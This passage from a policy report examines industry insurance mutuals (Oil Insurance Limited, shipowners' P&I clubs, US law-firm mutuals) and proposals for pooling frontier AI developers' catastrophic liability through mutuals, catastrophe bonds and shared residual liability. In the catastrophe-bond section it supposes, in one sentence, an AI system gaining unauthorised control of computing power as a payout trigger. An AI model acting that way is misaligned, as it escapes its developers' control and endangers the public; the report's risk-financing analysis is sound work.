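OIL also decided in advance when the same restrictions would apply to storms in other regions. They would take effect in the next policy year if one event in a region cost OIL $750 million, or if several cost it $1 billion within five years. Members therefore don't have to argue after a disaster about who should pay for the next one, when each already knows which outcome would favor it.

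Setting prices by past losses can undercharge for risks that have not yet caused a loss. In the rest of the Atlantic region, OIL gave property in the Caribbean and the eastern seaboard states a storm weight of zero because those areas had not historically produced losses for it. Owners of that property paid nothing into the special storm pools for it, although hurricanes strike both areas.

Separating the exposed members kept the others from paying too much, but it also undid much of the pooling. Storm losses in the same part of the Gulf are correlated, so companies with platforms there gain less from insuring one another than from sharing risk with the owner of a mine in Australia. OIL eventually stopped covering storm damage to offshore property in the Gulf, the risk that had nearly broken up the pool. It explained that the alternatives were expensive or of limited value to the mutual,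 and that "membership demand for the product is low".

### Recovery and recent results

According to Insurance Day's *OIL ends ‘very good year’ by adding two more members*, which probably refers to 2012, OIL's membership had fallen to 52. It was 55 in June 2013, over 60 in March 2022 and 72 at the end of 2024. The companies that joined in the year to March 2022 included the electricity suppliers Edison International, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, and CEZ of the Czech Republic.

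The utilities' arrival suggests that they no longer saw OIL mainly as a fund for oil platforms. The new storm rules are a likely reason, though high prices from commercial insurers could also have led them to join.

OIL's annual results still swing widely. It lost $675.6 million in 2018 and made a profit of $1.03 billion in 2019, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Profits slide at OIL as mutual welcomes five new members* (2021). This is partly because OIL records a loss when the damage happens but collects the premiums that pay for it over the next five years. Heavy claims therefore lower the result for that year, and the later premiums raise the results for the years that follow.

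OIL's profit also depends heavily on its investments, which earned $420 million of the $467 million profit in 2020 and $608 million of the $646 million in 2012. World stock markets fell in 2018 and rose strongly in 2019, which may explain much of the swing in profit between those years.

More recent results have been good. The mutual made $667.5 million in 2021 and, according to The Royal Gazette's *Everen Ltd reports net income of $679.5m in FY 2023* (2024), $679.5 million in 2023. Its chief executive called 2024 one of its best years ever, thanks to strong investments and modest losses. In March 2025 the board announced a $350 million dividend, bringing total dividends over 12 years to more than $3.8 billion.

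### Inspections and a member's own record

Marsh lists "No requirement for engineering inspections or visits" among the advantages of joining OIL. Unlike NEIL, OIL does most of its checking when a company applies. It examines every loss above $5 million that the applicant had in the previous ten years, and can refuse the application or set a higher deductible. It can later end a member's cover if the member stops meeting the entry conditions, but without inspections it would have trouble noticing that a refinery had cut its maintenance budget.

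Members meet at the mutual's conference, which is very different from INPO's annual meeting about plants' grades. More than 90 representatives of energy companies attended in March 2025, and experts spoke about subjects such as carbon capture and lawsuits over climate change.

A member's own losses did not affect its pool percentage under the 2013 plan. Two refiners with the same assets, limits and deductibles had the same percentage, even if one had three fires in five years and the other had none. The refiner with the fires paid more only through its deductibles and any retrospective premium it had chosen.

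OIL once adjusted premiums for each member's loss record, and in 2013 it proposed to do so again. It would have compared a member's losses over five years with the average for all members, then multiplied the member's weighted assets by a factor above 1 for a worse record or below 1 for a better one. If members paid $600 million a year in total, a member with a 2% share would pay $12 million, and a factor of 1.2 would add about $2.4 million, much less than the $10 million deductible on a single fire.

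Oil Insurance Limited (2013) expected members to vote on the proposal that September. The company's 2016 announcement of the finished rewrite does not mention the proposal, so it is unclear whether a member's record affects the price it pays today.

Five years of losses reveal little about the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose one company has a 1% chance each year of a $250 million fire and another has a 2% chance. The chance of going five years without such a fire is about 95% for the first company and 90% for the second. Pricing based on their loss records would usually treat the two alike, and would sometimes charge the safer company more because it had been unlucky. An inspector who examined the pipes and maintenance logs could better judge which company was riskier.

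OIL's members have other reasons to be careful. They bear the deductible, any damage above the limit, and the income they lose while a plant is shut, unless they insure these elsewhere. According to the UK government's guidance, members often need extra commercial insurance to "wrap around" their OIL policies. The commercial insurers may send their own engineers to inspect plants, and OIL then benefits from inspections it doesn't pay for.

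OIL has paid claims for half a century, which is good evidence that a mutual can survive with little monitoring. Nobody has compared its members' accident rates with those of similar companies outside OIL, so this record doesn't show that members became safer. Monitoring has also been less necessary for OIL because its members are large and creditworthy, work in many industries and countries, and have enough ordinary losses for OIL to see which sectors cost more.

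The amounts at stake are also small for companies of this size. If 72 members split a full $450 million loss equally, each would pay $6.25 million, spread over five years. Few would spend much on inspecting 71 other companies to avoid a bill that size. If the limit were $15 billion, close to what American reactor operators could owe together after an accident, each member would pay about $208 million and have a much stronger reason to want the other members' plants inspected.

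## Mutuals among direct competitors: shipowners and large law firms

Shipowners compete for cargo and large law firms compete for clients, yet both groups have pooled their liability for decades. This direct competition makes them more like AI developers than most nuclear utilities are. Their mutuals also pay mainly for harm to others, which OIL mostly excludes. But while members share the moderate claims, they pass most of the cost of the largest ones to commercial reinsurers.

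### How shipowners share a claim

A ship can injure its crew, spill oil, ruin its cargo or knock down a bridge. Shipowners insure these liabilities, called protection and indemnity (P&I) risks, through non-profit mutuals known as clubs. Twelve clubs form the International Group, which covers most of the world's ocean-going ships. The clubs share large claims through a pool.

The layers for the policy year that began in February 2026, according to UK P&I Club's *Circular 22.25* and related notices, are:

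| Part of one claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All 12 clubs, through the pool |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mainly commercial reinsurers, under a contract the clubs buy together |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurers, under a separate "overspill" policy |
| Above $3.35 billion | The clubs, which can bill their members |

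Suppose a ship causes $500 million of damage. Its club pays $10 million, the pool pays $90 million and the reinsurance pays $400 million. If the clubs contributed equally to the pool, the ship's own club would pay $17.5 million in total and each of the others $7.5 million. Real shares vary because the clubs differ in size.

The clubs also own Hydra, a captive insurer in Bermuda that reinsures the part of the pool above $30 million. Each club has a separate account in Hydra, so one club's creditors can't take another's money. The International Group of P&I Clubs explains that Hydra lets the clubs keep premiums they would otherwise pay to commercial reinsurers.

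The clubs' reinsurance was seriously tested in March 2024, when a container ship destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2025/26* describes the next renewal as challenging, and prices rose for every type of ship. But the reinsurers kept providing cover, and a year later the clubs bought $250 million more. Reinsurers are more cautious about correlated losses. In the upper layers they cover pandemics and malicious cyberattacks on an "aggregated" basis, which normally means the limit applies to the year's total rather than to each claim.

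The cost of this reinsurance depends on the type of ship. For 2026/27, Steamship Mutual's *Circular No. L.471* lists a 15% increase for container ships and an 8% cut for tankers carrying crude and other heavy oils, in line with each type's claims. The owner of a container ship of 200,000 gross tons (a measure of its internal volume) pays about $205,000, $27,000 more than the year before. A careful container line pays the same rate as a careless one, so this part of the price does little to reward safety. An owner's own record has more effect on the premium for smaller claims.

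### Supplementary calls and the cost of leaving

Liability claims can take years to settle, so a club keeps the accounts for each policy year open. If claims turn out higher than expected, it can bill that year's members again through a supplementary call. An owner that moves its ships to another club remains liable for these calls until the old club closes the year.

The owner can settle this debt early by paying a release call. Suppose the owner leaves the club with two years still open, each with an expected premium of $1 million, and the club sets release percentages of 5% and 15%. The owner can pay $200,000 and owe no more ordinary calls for those years, or give the club a bank guarantee instead. The owner would still owe its share of any overspill claim. OIL's withdrawal premium covers losses that have already happened, whereas a release call also includes a margin for bad surprises.

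A club could deter members from leaving by charging them a high release call. The *International Group Agreement 2023* (International Group of P&I Clubs, 2023), a contract among the clubs, therefore requires each club to publish its release call percentages and explain them using actuarial evidence. A departing owner can ask a committee to check that the club has charged it the same percentage as other members in similar circumstances.

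### Limits on undercutting

The agreement also restricts how clubs compete for one another's members. If clubs won new members by undercharging them, existing members would subsidise the newcomers, and the other clubs would help pay the newcomers' large claims through the pool.

The rules depend on when the owner decides to move. Policy years start on 20 February. Suppose an owner's current club would charge $1 million for its fleet:

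- If the owner signs a binding agreement with a new club by 30 September, the new club can charge less, say $850,000, as long as the price is not "unreasonably low".
- If the owner signs later, the new club must charge at least $1 million for the first year, unless the committee finds that price unreasonably high.

The committee has three members. Each side picks one from a list of the clubs' nominees, but can't pick its own nominee. Those two then choose an independent third member. The committee considers the owner's past claims and the ship's type, crewing, trade and flag.

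A club that breaks the pricing rules loses most of its access to the pool for the ship involved for two years, and can't use the shared reinsurance for the first $150 million of a claim. If the ship caused $100 million of damage during that time, the club would owe all of it, instead of the $17.5 million it would owe in the equal-shares example. It could buy its own reinsurance, but that would use up much of what it gained by winning the customer.

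Before insuring a ship, a new club must also obtain the owner's record from the old club, including everything that might affect an underwriter's view of the risk. If the owner refuses to release the record, no other club in the Group may insure the ship. This stops bad operators from escaping their history by switching clubs, which is one of the main ways adverse selection could damage the pool. The record passes from one insurer to another, so the owner doesn't have to give it to a rival shipping company.

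### How European authorities treated the agreement

An agreement among insurers not to undercut one another closely resembles price-fixing. EU law generally bans such agreements, but allows them if they produce benefits that customers share and restrict competition no more than necessary. On 16 December 1985 the European Commission exempted the clubs' agreement for ten years, and on 12 April 1999 it granted an exemption for another ten.

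The price floor now applies only to the cost of claims, pool contributions and reinsurance. Clubs can still compete on their administrative costs, and have had to publish the ratio of those costs since their 1998/99 accounts. The timing suggests the clubs accepted more competition on overheads to win the second exemption.

By the time that exemption expired, the EU had stopped granting individual exemptions, and companies had to judge for themselves whether their agreements were legal. The Commission opened a new investigation in 2010 and closed it in July 2012. The clubs then amended the agreement again. Closing the case did not amount to approving the agreement, but the clubs have kept its main restrictions.

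The history shows that a regulator can tolerate limits on price competition between insurers when a pool depends on those limits. It is less relevant to whether rivals may coordinate the business they insure, because the agreement doesn't set freight rates or control which cargoes shipowners carry. The history also doesn't settle how US antitrust law would treat AI developers.

### Ship surveys and shipowners' losses

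Clubs commonly send surveyors to inspect older ships before accepting them, and can require repairs or refuse cover. Refusal is a serious threat because it can keep a tanker out of most major oil ports. The surveyors work for the club or for independent firms, so owners don't have to let a competitor's engineers aboard.

But a refusal by one club may only move the ship to another. If the current club declines to quote, the price floor for late moves no longer applies, and another club can take the ship for less. The second club will at least have seen the ship's record.

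It is hard to tell whether the clubs have reduced losses. Corrigan (2025), in *Group Reinsurance Rates 2026/27*, describes two fairly quiet years for pool claims, 2022/23 and 2023/24, followed by two years closer to the higher level of 2019 to 2022. These figures show no steady decline, and they cover only claims above a club's $10 million retention. Fewer large ships sink than in the 1990s, but international safety rules, port inspections and better navigation could each explain that. Most ocean-going ships belong to a Group club, so there are few similar ships outside the clubs to compare them with.

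### The law firms' mutuals

*Mutually Assured Protection Among Large U.S. Law Firms* (Connecticut Insurance Law Journal, 2017), by law professors Baker and Swedloff, is the most detailed account of mutuals among American law firms. They interviewed 53 people, including 16 general counsels or associate general counsels (lawyers who advise their own firm), 9 insurance brokers and 8 underwriters. They found many interviewees through earlier ones, so the sample was not random. They also observed insurance programmes and sent drafts to some interviewees for correction.

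Interviews are a good way to learn how secretive organisations work, but they are weaker evidence of how well those organisations work, because many of the interviewees were describing an insurer they had chosen, managed or competed with.

The mutuals cover malpractice, meaning harm that lawyers' mistakes cause to clients and others. At the time of the study, the four that carried risk were:

| Mutual | Members | Lawyers | Risk it keeps |
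|---|---|---|---|
| ALAS | 213 firms across the country | 60,507 | Losses up to $5 million |
| BAR | Just under 20 New York firms | About 12,000 | A minority share of its members' policies |
| MPC | 9 large firms, with a core in San Francisco | Over 7,000 | The whole first layer of cover |
| AIM | 13 firms, mostly Californian | About 2,600 | About 5% of policies worth up to $9 million |

According to ALAS's *Our Story*, 35 law firms founded ALAS in 1979 with only $1 million of capital. They wanted an insurer that would stay in the market, because commercial insurers had been entering and leaving it. In 2026 ALAS insured 224 firms, including 95 of the Am Law 200, a list of the highest-earning US law firms. It offers coverage of up to $100 million per claim, but reinsurers cover most of a claim that size.

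### Audits and peer pressure

Member law firms tell their mutual about their finances, management, strategic plans and possible malpractice claims. Before admitting a firm, ALAS examines its management structure, its past claims and how it tries to prevent losses. Each member appoints a partner to work with ALAS's loss-prevention lawyers, who are former partners of established firms. A firm's general counsel can call these lawyers for advice on a difficult conflict of interest, such as having two clients on opposite sides of a deal.

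MPC audits its members every year. One interviewee from outside MPC said the auditors could walk the hallways, pick a lawyer and ask whether that person had read the firm's manual. ALAS also audits its members extensively, but less often.

The discipline that Baker and Swedloff describe is mostly social, with money playing a smaller part. At some meetings members see one another's claims on a screen, and one interviewee said representatives went home determined not to be "the poster child at the next board meeting". The three smaller mutuals adjust premiums for unusually good or bad claims records, but ALAS charges every firm the same price per lawyer for the same limit and retention. A firm with many claims pays more at ALAS mainly through its retentions.

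The firms seem to accept this pressure because it comes from fellow lawyers. General counsels said that they would resent an outside insurer telling them how to run their firms, but that they owned the mutual and had asked it to make these demands. But some American cities prefer commercial insurers to municipal pools because the commercial insurers interfere less with their police, according to research by John Rappaport that Baker and Swedloff cite.

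### Secrets between rival firms

The law-firm mutuals share little information with outsiders. The three smaller ones publish no annual reports, and Baker and Swedloff left out many details to protect their sources. But Baker and Swedloff describe no formal rules to stop one member from exploiting what it learns about another.

At ALAS, permanent staff handle claims and advise members, so a firm can often discuss a mistake without telling a competitor. Staff from the broker Aon manage BAR and AIM. MPC relies more on its members, who audit one another and help settle one another's claims. One commercial insurance executive thought firms could ask each other such intrusive questions because there were about ten of them and "you're all going to the Olympic Club together", a private club in San Francisco.

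The type of information that law firms disclose to a mutual probably also makes pooling easier. A rival that learned of a firm's weak finances might poach its partners, but learning how the firm checks for conflicts of interest or avoids missed deadlines wouldn't reveal how it attracts clients. Pooling would be harder in an industry where an inspector had to see the product's most valuable secrets to judge its safety.

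### Did malpractice losses fall?

The best figures come from ALAS's annual reports from the early 1980s to 2013. Baker and Swedloff counted "real claims", which exclude claims ALAS initially judged meritless, in *Liability Insurer Data as a Window on Lawyers' Professional Liability* (2015). The number of real claims per thousand lawyers fell after a peak in the 1990s, and the average inflation-adjusted loss per claim also fell.

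Better loss prevention could explain the decline, but so could other factors. ALAS selects careful firms, and large firms in general have centralised their risk management. Measuring from a peak also makes a decline more likely, even if nothing has improved. The paper warns against generalising from the data.

Comparisons with other insurers are no more conclusive. A senior executive at a commercial insurer told Baker and Swedloff that ALAS's losses were no better or worse than the rest of the market's. He had a reason to play down a competitor's strengths, but he could be right even if ALAS's advice works, because commercial insurers and brokers have copied it. Aon, for example, set up its own loss-prevention unit to compete with ALAS. If this copying also made other law firms safer, comparing losses would underestimate what the mutuals had achieved.

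Another commercial executive said that MPC had "unbelievably good results" and that its members credited peer review. The praise is more persuasive coming from a competitor, but MPC has only nine firms, which had known one another for years and could choose whom to admit.

### Why firms stay when they could pay less

The executive who doubted ALAS's results also estimated that a firm with an excellent claims record could pay 30 to 35% less in the commercial market. A gap that large could cause adverse selection, with the safest firms leaving for cheaper cover. But ALAS's *Key Attributes of Our Mutual Company* reports that 98% to 100% of its business renewed in each of the 20 years to 2024. At 98% a year, ALAS would lose about a third of its original members over 20 years, so the figures allow for some gradual departures but don't suggest that safe firms rushed to leave.

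Members told Baker and Swedloff that they were paying for stability. In the mid-1980s, total premiums for general liability insurance in the United States more than doubled in two years while the supply of cover shrank. A firm that left its mutual to save money might be unable to find cover in the next crisis. Members also trusted the mutual to look for reasons to pay a claim, while they expected a commercial insurer to look for reasons to refuse.

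A different group of about 15 firms set up a mutual called PLUG to provide an upper layer of insurance that they could not buy during the crisis of the 1980s. PLUG didn't have the audits and committees of the other mutuals, and it stopped selling policies once commercial cover returned in 1992. Rivals can therefore pool a risk without supervising one another, but such a pool may not last once the shortage ends.

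### What holds a pool of rivals together

A large membership reduces each member's share of a claim. If ALAS's members in 2017 had split a $5 million loss in proportion to how many lawyers each had, a firm with 500 lawyers would have paid about $41,000. In MPC, with 7,000 lawyers, the same firm would have paid about $357,000. The larger share gives MPC's members more reason to inspect one another, which may help explain why their audits are so intrusive.

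MPC and BAR have both lasted since around 1980 with fewer than 25 members, so a mutual doesn't need hundreds of members. But both leave the largest losses to commercial insurers. A pool that covered those losses itself would need more members, or much richer ones.

Frequent, moderate claims help insurers tell safer members from riskier ones. Suppose the average shipping company has 20 small claims a year. If the claims are independent, bad luck alone will push that number above 30 only about once in 75 years, so a company with 40 claims is almost certainly riskier than average. OIL can learn much less about a member from five years without a major fire. Regular claims also give most members something back for their premiums, and each member has reason to want the mutual to treat claimants fairly, because it may soon have a claim of its own.

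Competitors find it easier to reveal their weaknesses to professional inspectors, such as ship surveyors and ALAS's staff, who can learn about many companies without working for a rival. Competitors can also inspect one another directly, as they did at MPC, but MPC had the advantage of being a small group of firms with long-standing personal ties.

All these arrangements rely on outside insurers to cover losses that the members can't comfortably share. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that would cover a few AI developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Shipowners and law firms do nearly the reverse, sharing ordinary claims among themselves and buying reinsurance for catastrophes.

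## Proposals for a mutual or shared liability among AI developers

Three proposals for pooling AI developers' risks differ on which losses to share, and none has yet been implemented. Cristian Trout wants a law that pushes the leading developers into a mutual that covers catastrophes. Nicholas Stetler would have the industry pool its smaller, recurring losses and leave catastrophes to federal reinsurance. Ben Gil Friedman would make the other developers pay whatever a failed developer couldn't.

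### Compulsory cover for catastrophes

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, from December 2025, Trout proposes an insurance requirement with four main terms:

- It applies only to the few developers at the very frontier.
- Their policies must cover catastrophes that the law names, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
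- The limit must be about $2 billion or more.
- The insurer needs a strong financial rating, such as an A from AM Best, and can't be a captive that belongs to one developer.

Existing policies fall far short of this. From his conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of such cover, at 6 to 10% of the limit per year, but that cover much beyond $500 million would probably be unavailable. At those rates, a $500 million policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. By his figures, ordinary cyber insurance with the same limit would typically cost $250,000 to $2.5 million.

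The insurance requirement would leave developers needing an insurer that doesn't yet exist, so Trout wants the government to give them two options. The developers could form a mutual, which would return its surpluses to them. If they couldn't agree on one, the government could make commercial insurers form a joint underwriting association, a pool for risks that the ordinary market refuses. He expects the association to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent losses, so the prospect of it should encourage developers to form a mutual.

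Either insurer would probably have a monopoly, which Trout counts as an advantage. In a January 2026 article, Trout explains why with the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next to it, but its owner gains nothing from protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood does gain, so it has more reason to pay for fire prevention. An insurer of every frontier developer would have the same reason to fund safety research that all of them could use.

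### Why a low limit would fail

Trout contrasts his plan with a broader requirement that might be easier to pass. It would apply to many developers and to businesses that use AI, cover many kinds of harm, set limits of around $100 million, and let insurers write exclusions. He thinks insurers would readily sell these policies, but that the policies would do little for safety.

Insurers competing in a new market would keep prices low to win customers and collect claims data. They would learn about the risk from losses as they occurred, which works for small claims but not for a disaster that has never happened. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. Where it didn't, an insurer that could lose no more than $100 million would still have little reason to set up a team to study disasters costing billions.

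The largest companies would also avoid outside insurers by using captives, which Google and Microsoft already own. A captive has little independence from its owner, so it is unlikely to object when the owner rushes a model to market. Smaller developers that couldn't afford to insure themselves would have to buy expensive policies or go uninsured.

Trout's $2 billion limit is small beside the disasters he has in mind. He puts the global cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at about $10 billion. He concedes that pooling is not a very effective way to spread such risks, but argues that an insurer with $2 billion at stake would study the risk, watch its policyholders and insist on safeguards. The plan is therefore mainly a way to pay for prevention, and victims of a large catastrophe would still go mostly uncompensated.

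The choice between a mutual and an association may also influence developers less than Trout hopes. He expects premiums to be high but affordable for major developers. If so, a developer might prefer to pay higher premiums to a pool of commercial insurers than to show its systems to an insurer that its rivals partly own.

### Pricing a risk with no record

The main objection to Trout's plan comes from Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied the record of cyber insurance. They argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that encourages developers to reduce their risks, because insurers can't tell how safe each company's technology is. Trout accepts that the problem is serious but offers several replies.

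Insurers can base premiums on things they can measure, such as the size of a company's operations and the sectors it serves. Two developers of the same size serving the same sectors would pay the same premium even if one tested its models for months and the other for days. But both would pay more as they deployed more AI, which would discourage them from expanding too fast.

Insurers can also make safeguards a condition of cover, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. AI systems are cheaper to test than nuclear reactors because testers can attack a live model to see how it fails.

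Finally, Trout argues that insurers have priced some rare disasters well. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government study had estimated one per 20,000. Trout says the insurers had the right order of magnitude. But insurers were unprepared for the attacks of September 11, 2001, and for business losses in the COVID-19 pandemic. Trout concludes that insurers cope well enough with dangers they have thought about, even very uncertain ones, but cope badly with unforeseen ones.

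He therefore wants insurers to work through imagined AI disasters. AI Frontiers published a similar proposal in August 2026, in which Daniel Carpenter pointed out that the federal government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks.

The nuclear estimate is encouraging, but it is a single success with a technology that changes slowly. The reply about safeguards is stronger, because an insurer can require sensible precautions without knowing the probability of a disaster.

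The Effective Altruism Forum post *investigating an insurance for ai startup* describes frontier developers as poor customers for insurance because they are large enough to do mostly without it and know far more about the risk than an insurer does. A legal requirement to buy insurance deals with the first problem. A mutual could reduce the second by borrowing engineers from its members, as the nuclear industry's inspectors do.

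### Liability law and the incentive to keep standards low

An insurer that covers a whole industry has a reason to keep the industry's safety standards from rising. Under ordinary negligence law, courts often compare a company's conduct with the best practice in its industry. If a mutual's research produced a better way to contain a dangerous model, any member that failed to adopt it could look negligent. Trout warns that such an insurer might help its worst members catch up but avoid raising the standard for everyone.

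His remedy is strict liability, under which a developer pays for a catastrophe whether or not it was careless. The insurer could then save money only by preventing harm, not by arguing about standards. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, published a draft bill for states to adopt that would impose strict liability. It declares the development, training and release of a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously.

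### A mutual as one layer among several

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, has 37 authors, including people from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trout is the lead author, and the others don't necessarily endorse everything in it. Most of the report is about insuring businesses that use AI agents. For catastrophes at the frontier developers themselves, it recommends combining four things:

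- a mutual, in the form of a group captive, through which the developers insure one another
- catastrophe bonds, which pass part of the risk to investors
- special liability rules, possibly including strict liability and a duty on other developers to pay when one can't
- a government backstop above the private layers.

The report gives no dollar amounts for the layers. It describes a mutual that would work with commercial insurers and reinsurers but would not get most of its money from them, so the developers would have to supply much of the capital. In the mutuals of shipowners and law firms, by contrast, reinsurers carry most of the largest claims.

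Proponents of a government backstop answer the moral hazard objection by arguing that the government is exposed anyway, because it could not credibly refuse to help after a disaster. If it promises help in advance, it can ask for premiums, better security and more openness in return. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons, which no private tester could produce.

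The paper describes the federal terrorism insurance programme as a plain subsidy and cites evidence that it has created moral hazard. It treats the Price-Anderson Act as a better model and describes the government as the Act's third layer of coverage, although for large reactors the Act only commits Congress to decide what to do once the industry's money runs out.

A harder problem is that the mutual's members could become poorer just when it needed their money. The same report warns that AI investment may be a bubble, which a catastrophic failure could burst. A developer that relied on new investment might then be unable to pay a call, even if its own models had worked perfectly.

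### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds avoid this problem because investors hand over the money before anything goes wrong. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that AI developers use them in this way:

1. A developer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds to investors and holds their money in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors a yearly return, called a coupon, which works like an insurance premium.
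3. If a disaster meets the definition in the bond, the company releases some or all of the money to pay for it, and the investors lose that amount.

The coupon would include a surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's safety practices, so safer developers would pay less. Investors would trust the index only if developers disclosed information and accepted outside audits.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and, because the risk is so uncertain, would demand a coupon of 10 to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if more companies joined or the law required it.

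The 2% expected annual loss is an assumption. If investors expected to lose 4% and applied the same multiples, the coupon would double and $50 million would buy only about $180 million to $250 million of cover.

Another difficulty is deciding when the bonds pay. A court judgment would be an accurate trigger, but victims might wait years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a set amount of computing power, would be a faster trigger, but a disaster could cause enormous harm without meeting the definition. Reti and Weil suggest using both: the event would move the money into escrow, and a court would later release it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which compares ways to insure failures of widely used models, also identifies the lack of a suitable trigger as the main obstacle.

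Investors also have reason to hesitate because an AI disaster would probably make AI shares fall at the same time as the bonds lost their value, whereas hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. Reti and Weil reply that investors could offset this by betting against technology shares. They add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this might show that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. It might also mean only that investors didn't understand the trigger.

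In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and his co-authors doubt that bonds could replace a mutual. Bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, and someone still has to assess the developer before investors can price its bonds. Bonds are also costly in years without a payout, because developers would never get back the $50 million they paid to investors, whereas a mutual's unspent premiums would still belong to its members.

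### Standards, incident reviews and shared research

In the most recent proposal, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Lawfare, September 2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani say more about what a mutual would do between disasters. They argue that it would enforce standards, have peers review incidents, and pool money for safety research. They think courts do this badly because lawsuits are slow and most end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

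All three authors work for a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Underwriting Superintelligence* introduces Kvist and Dattani as its co-founders and describes its business as standards, audits and insurance for AI agents. The company could benefit if lawmakers came to see insurance as the answer to AI risk. Trout's 2025 paper has a weaker conflict of interest because two research organisations funded it.

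CSIS describes a precedent for enforcing standards, in which insurers grade American communities on their enforcement of model building codes and set prices accordingly. The codes have no legal force by themselves, but state and local governments almost always adopt them. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* cites a precedent for shared research, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers founded in 1959 and which rates how well cars protect people in a crash.

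Incident reviews would be harder because a liability insurer may not want a clear account of what went wrong, which victims' lawyers could use as evidence. In his January article, Trout describes this problem in cyber insurance, where insurers sometimes provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. He thinks only the law can fix this, through disclosure rules and clearer liability. Under today's negligence rules, a mutual could easily hide the lessons that Trout, Kvist and Dattani want it to spread.

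Developers that agree on safety rules may also run into antitrust law. Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act protects insurers from much of federal antitrust law unless they organise a boycott, so a mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer. It could presumably reject one that failed a published standard. An agreement to delay new models would be riskier, because a court might see it as competitors limiting what they sell, not as insurance.

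Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues against letting developers choose the private organisations that certify them. He would instead require liability insurance, so that the insurer assessing a developer has its own capital at risk. A mutual would only partly address this concern about independence, because its capital would be at risk but the developers it inspects would own it.

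Trout answers that no single member would control the board. That should help against one reckless developer, but not if most members wanted looser rules. The founders of the nuclear industry's first mutual were partly trying to escape an insurer's engineering requirements.

### Making the other developers pay

A developer that causes a large enough disaster can't pay for all the damage. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a law that would make the other frontier developers pay the rest. He modelled it on state guaranty funds, which charge other insurers when one becomes insolvent.

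Normally, the other developers would pay nothing until the responsible developer had used up its ability to pay, a trigger he calls an exhaustion threshold. If a developer with $40 billion available caused $100 billion of harm, it would pay the $40 billion and the others would divide the remaining $60 billion in proportion to their risk scores. One with 30% of their combined score would owe $18 billion.

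Friedman suggests basing the score on measures such as the computing power a developer uses, the number of parameters in its models, and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, similarly charges banks according to a formula. But Friedman's measures mostly reflect size. A developer could lower its share by using less computing power, but testing its models more carefully would help only if the formula also counted safety practices.

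Friedman argues that the plan wouldn't make developers more careless, even though their rivals would pay for part of the damage. His main reason is that, under the exhaustion threshold, the responsible developer still loses everything it has, just as it would under ordinary law, so it has no new reason to take risks. He adds that moral hazard already exists, because developers can't pay for the worst disasters and the public bears the cost. His plan would move that cost to the rest of the industry, which is better able than the public to reduce the risk.

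This answer is good but incomplete, because the threshold also gives the developer responsible for the harm no new reason to be careful. In the example above, that developer would lose $40 billion whether the harm was $50 billion or $500 billion. Apart from the risk score's effect, any improvement in safety would have to come from developers pressuring one another. Friedman even suggests that moral hazard could help, since a developer that thinks its rivals have become reckless has more reason to restrain them. That is true only if the developer can find out what its rivals are doing and has some way to stop them.

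He also sees a drawback in waiting until a developer is ruined before the others have to pay. A bankrupt company's staff and models might go to a less careful owner or a foreign rival, and the company might have been close to an important safety discovery. The law could therefore set a lower threshold, such as a fixed sum or a percentage of what the company can pay, or let an official decide when the others must contribute. To limit the extra moral hazard, their money could be a loan that the responsible company had to repay, and that company could lose access to government grants.

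Friedman's article mentions no cap on what the other developers could owe. Without one, a large enough disaster could bankrupt a second developer and leave the rest owing even more. A cap would prevent this, as it does for reactor operators, but victims would then bear part of the cost.

The plan depends on the underlying liability law. Friedman acknowledges that if courts rarely hold a developer liable, the others will have little to fear. If courts do, developers might form a mutual to insure against their new liability. He points to law firms' mutuals as an example and suggests that a mutual could offer more cover to members that adopt more safety practices. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter version for an Oxford law blog, he stresses that developers might also find their own better solutions. He thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive antitrust law, but would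 write an exemption into the statute to be sure.

### A pool for ordinary losses

The earliest of these plans, from April 2025, uses an industry pool for smaller claims. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three tiers:

1. Frontier developers must buy private liability insurance.
2. A pool run by the industry absorbs losses that recur but are not catastrophic.
3. The federal government reinsures the rare, extreme losses.

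Stetler's proposal draws on federal support for nuclear power and for insurance against terrorism, crop losses and floods. He wants the government to keep private insurers in the market without having to license AI models or predict which ones will be dangerous.

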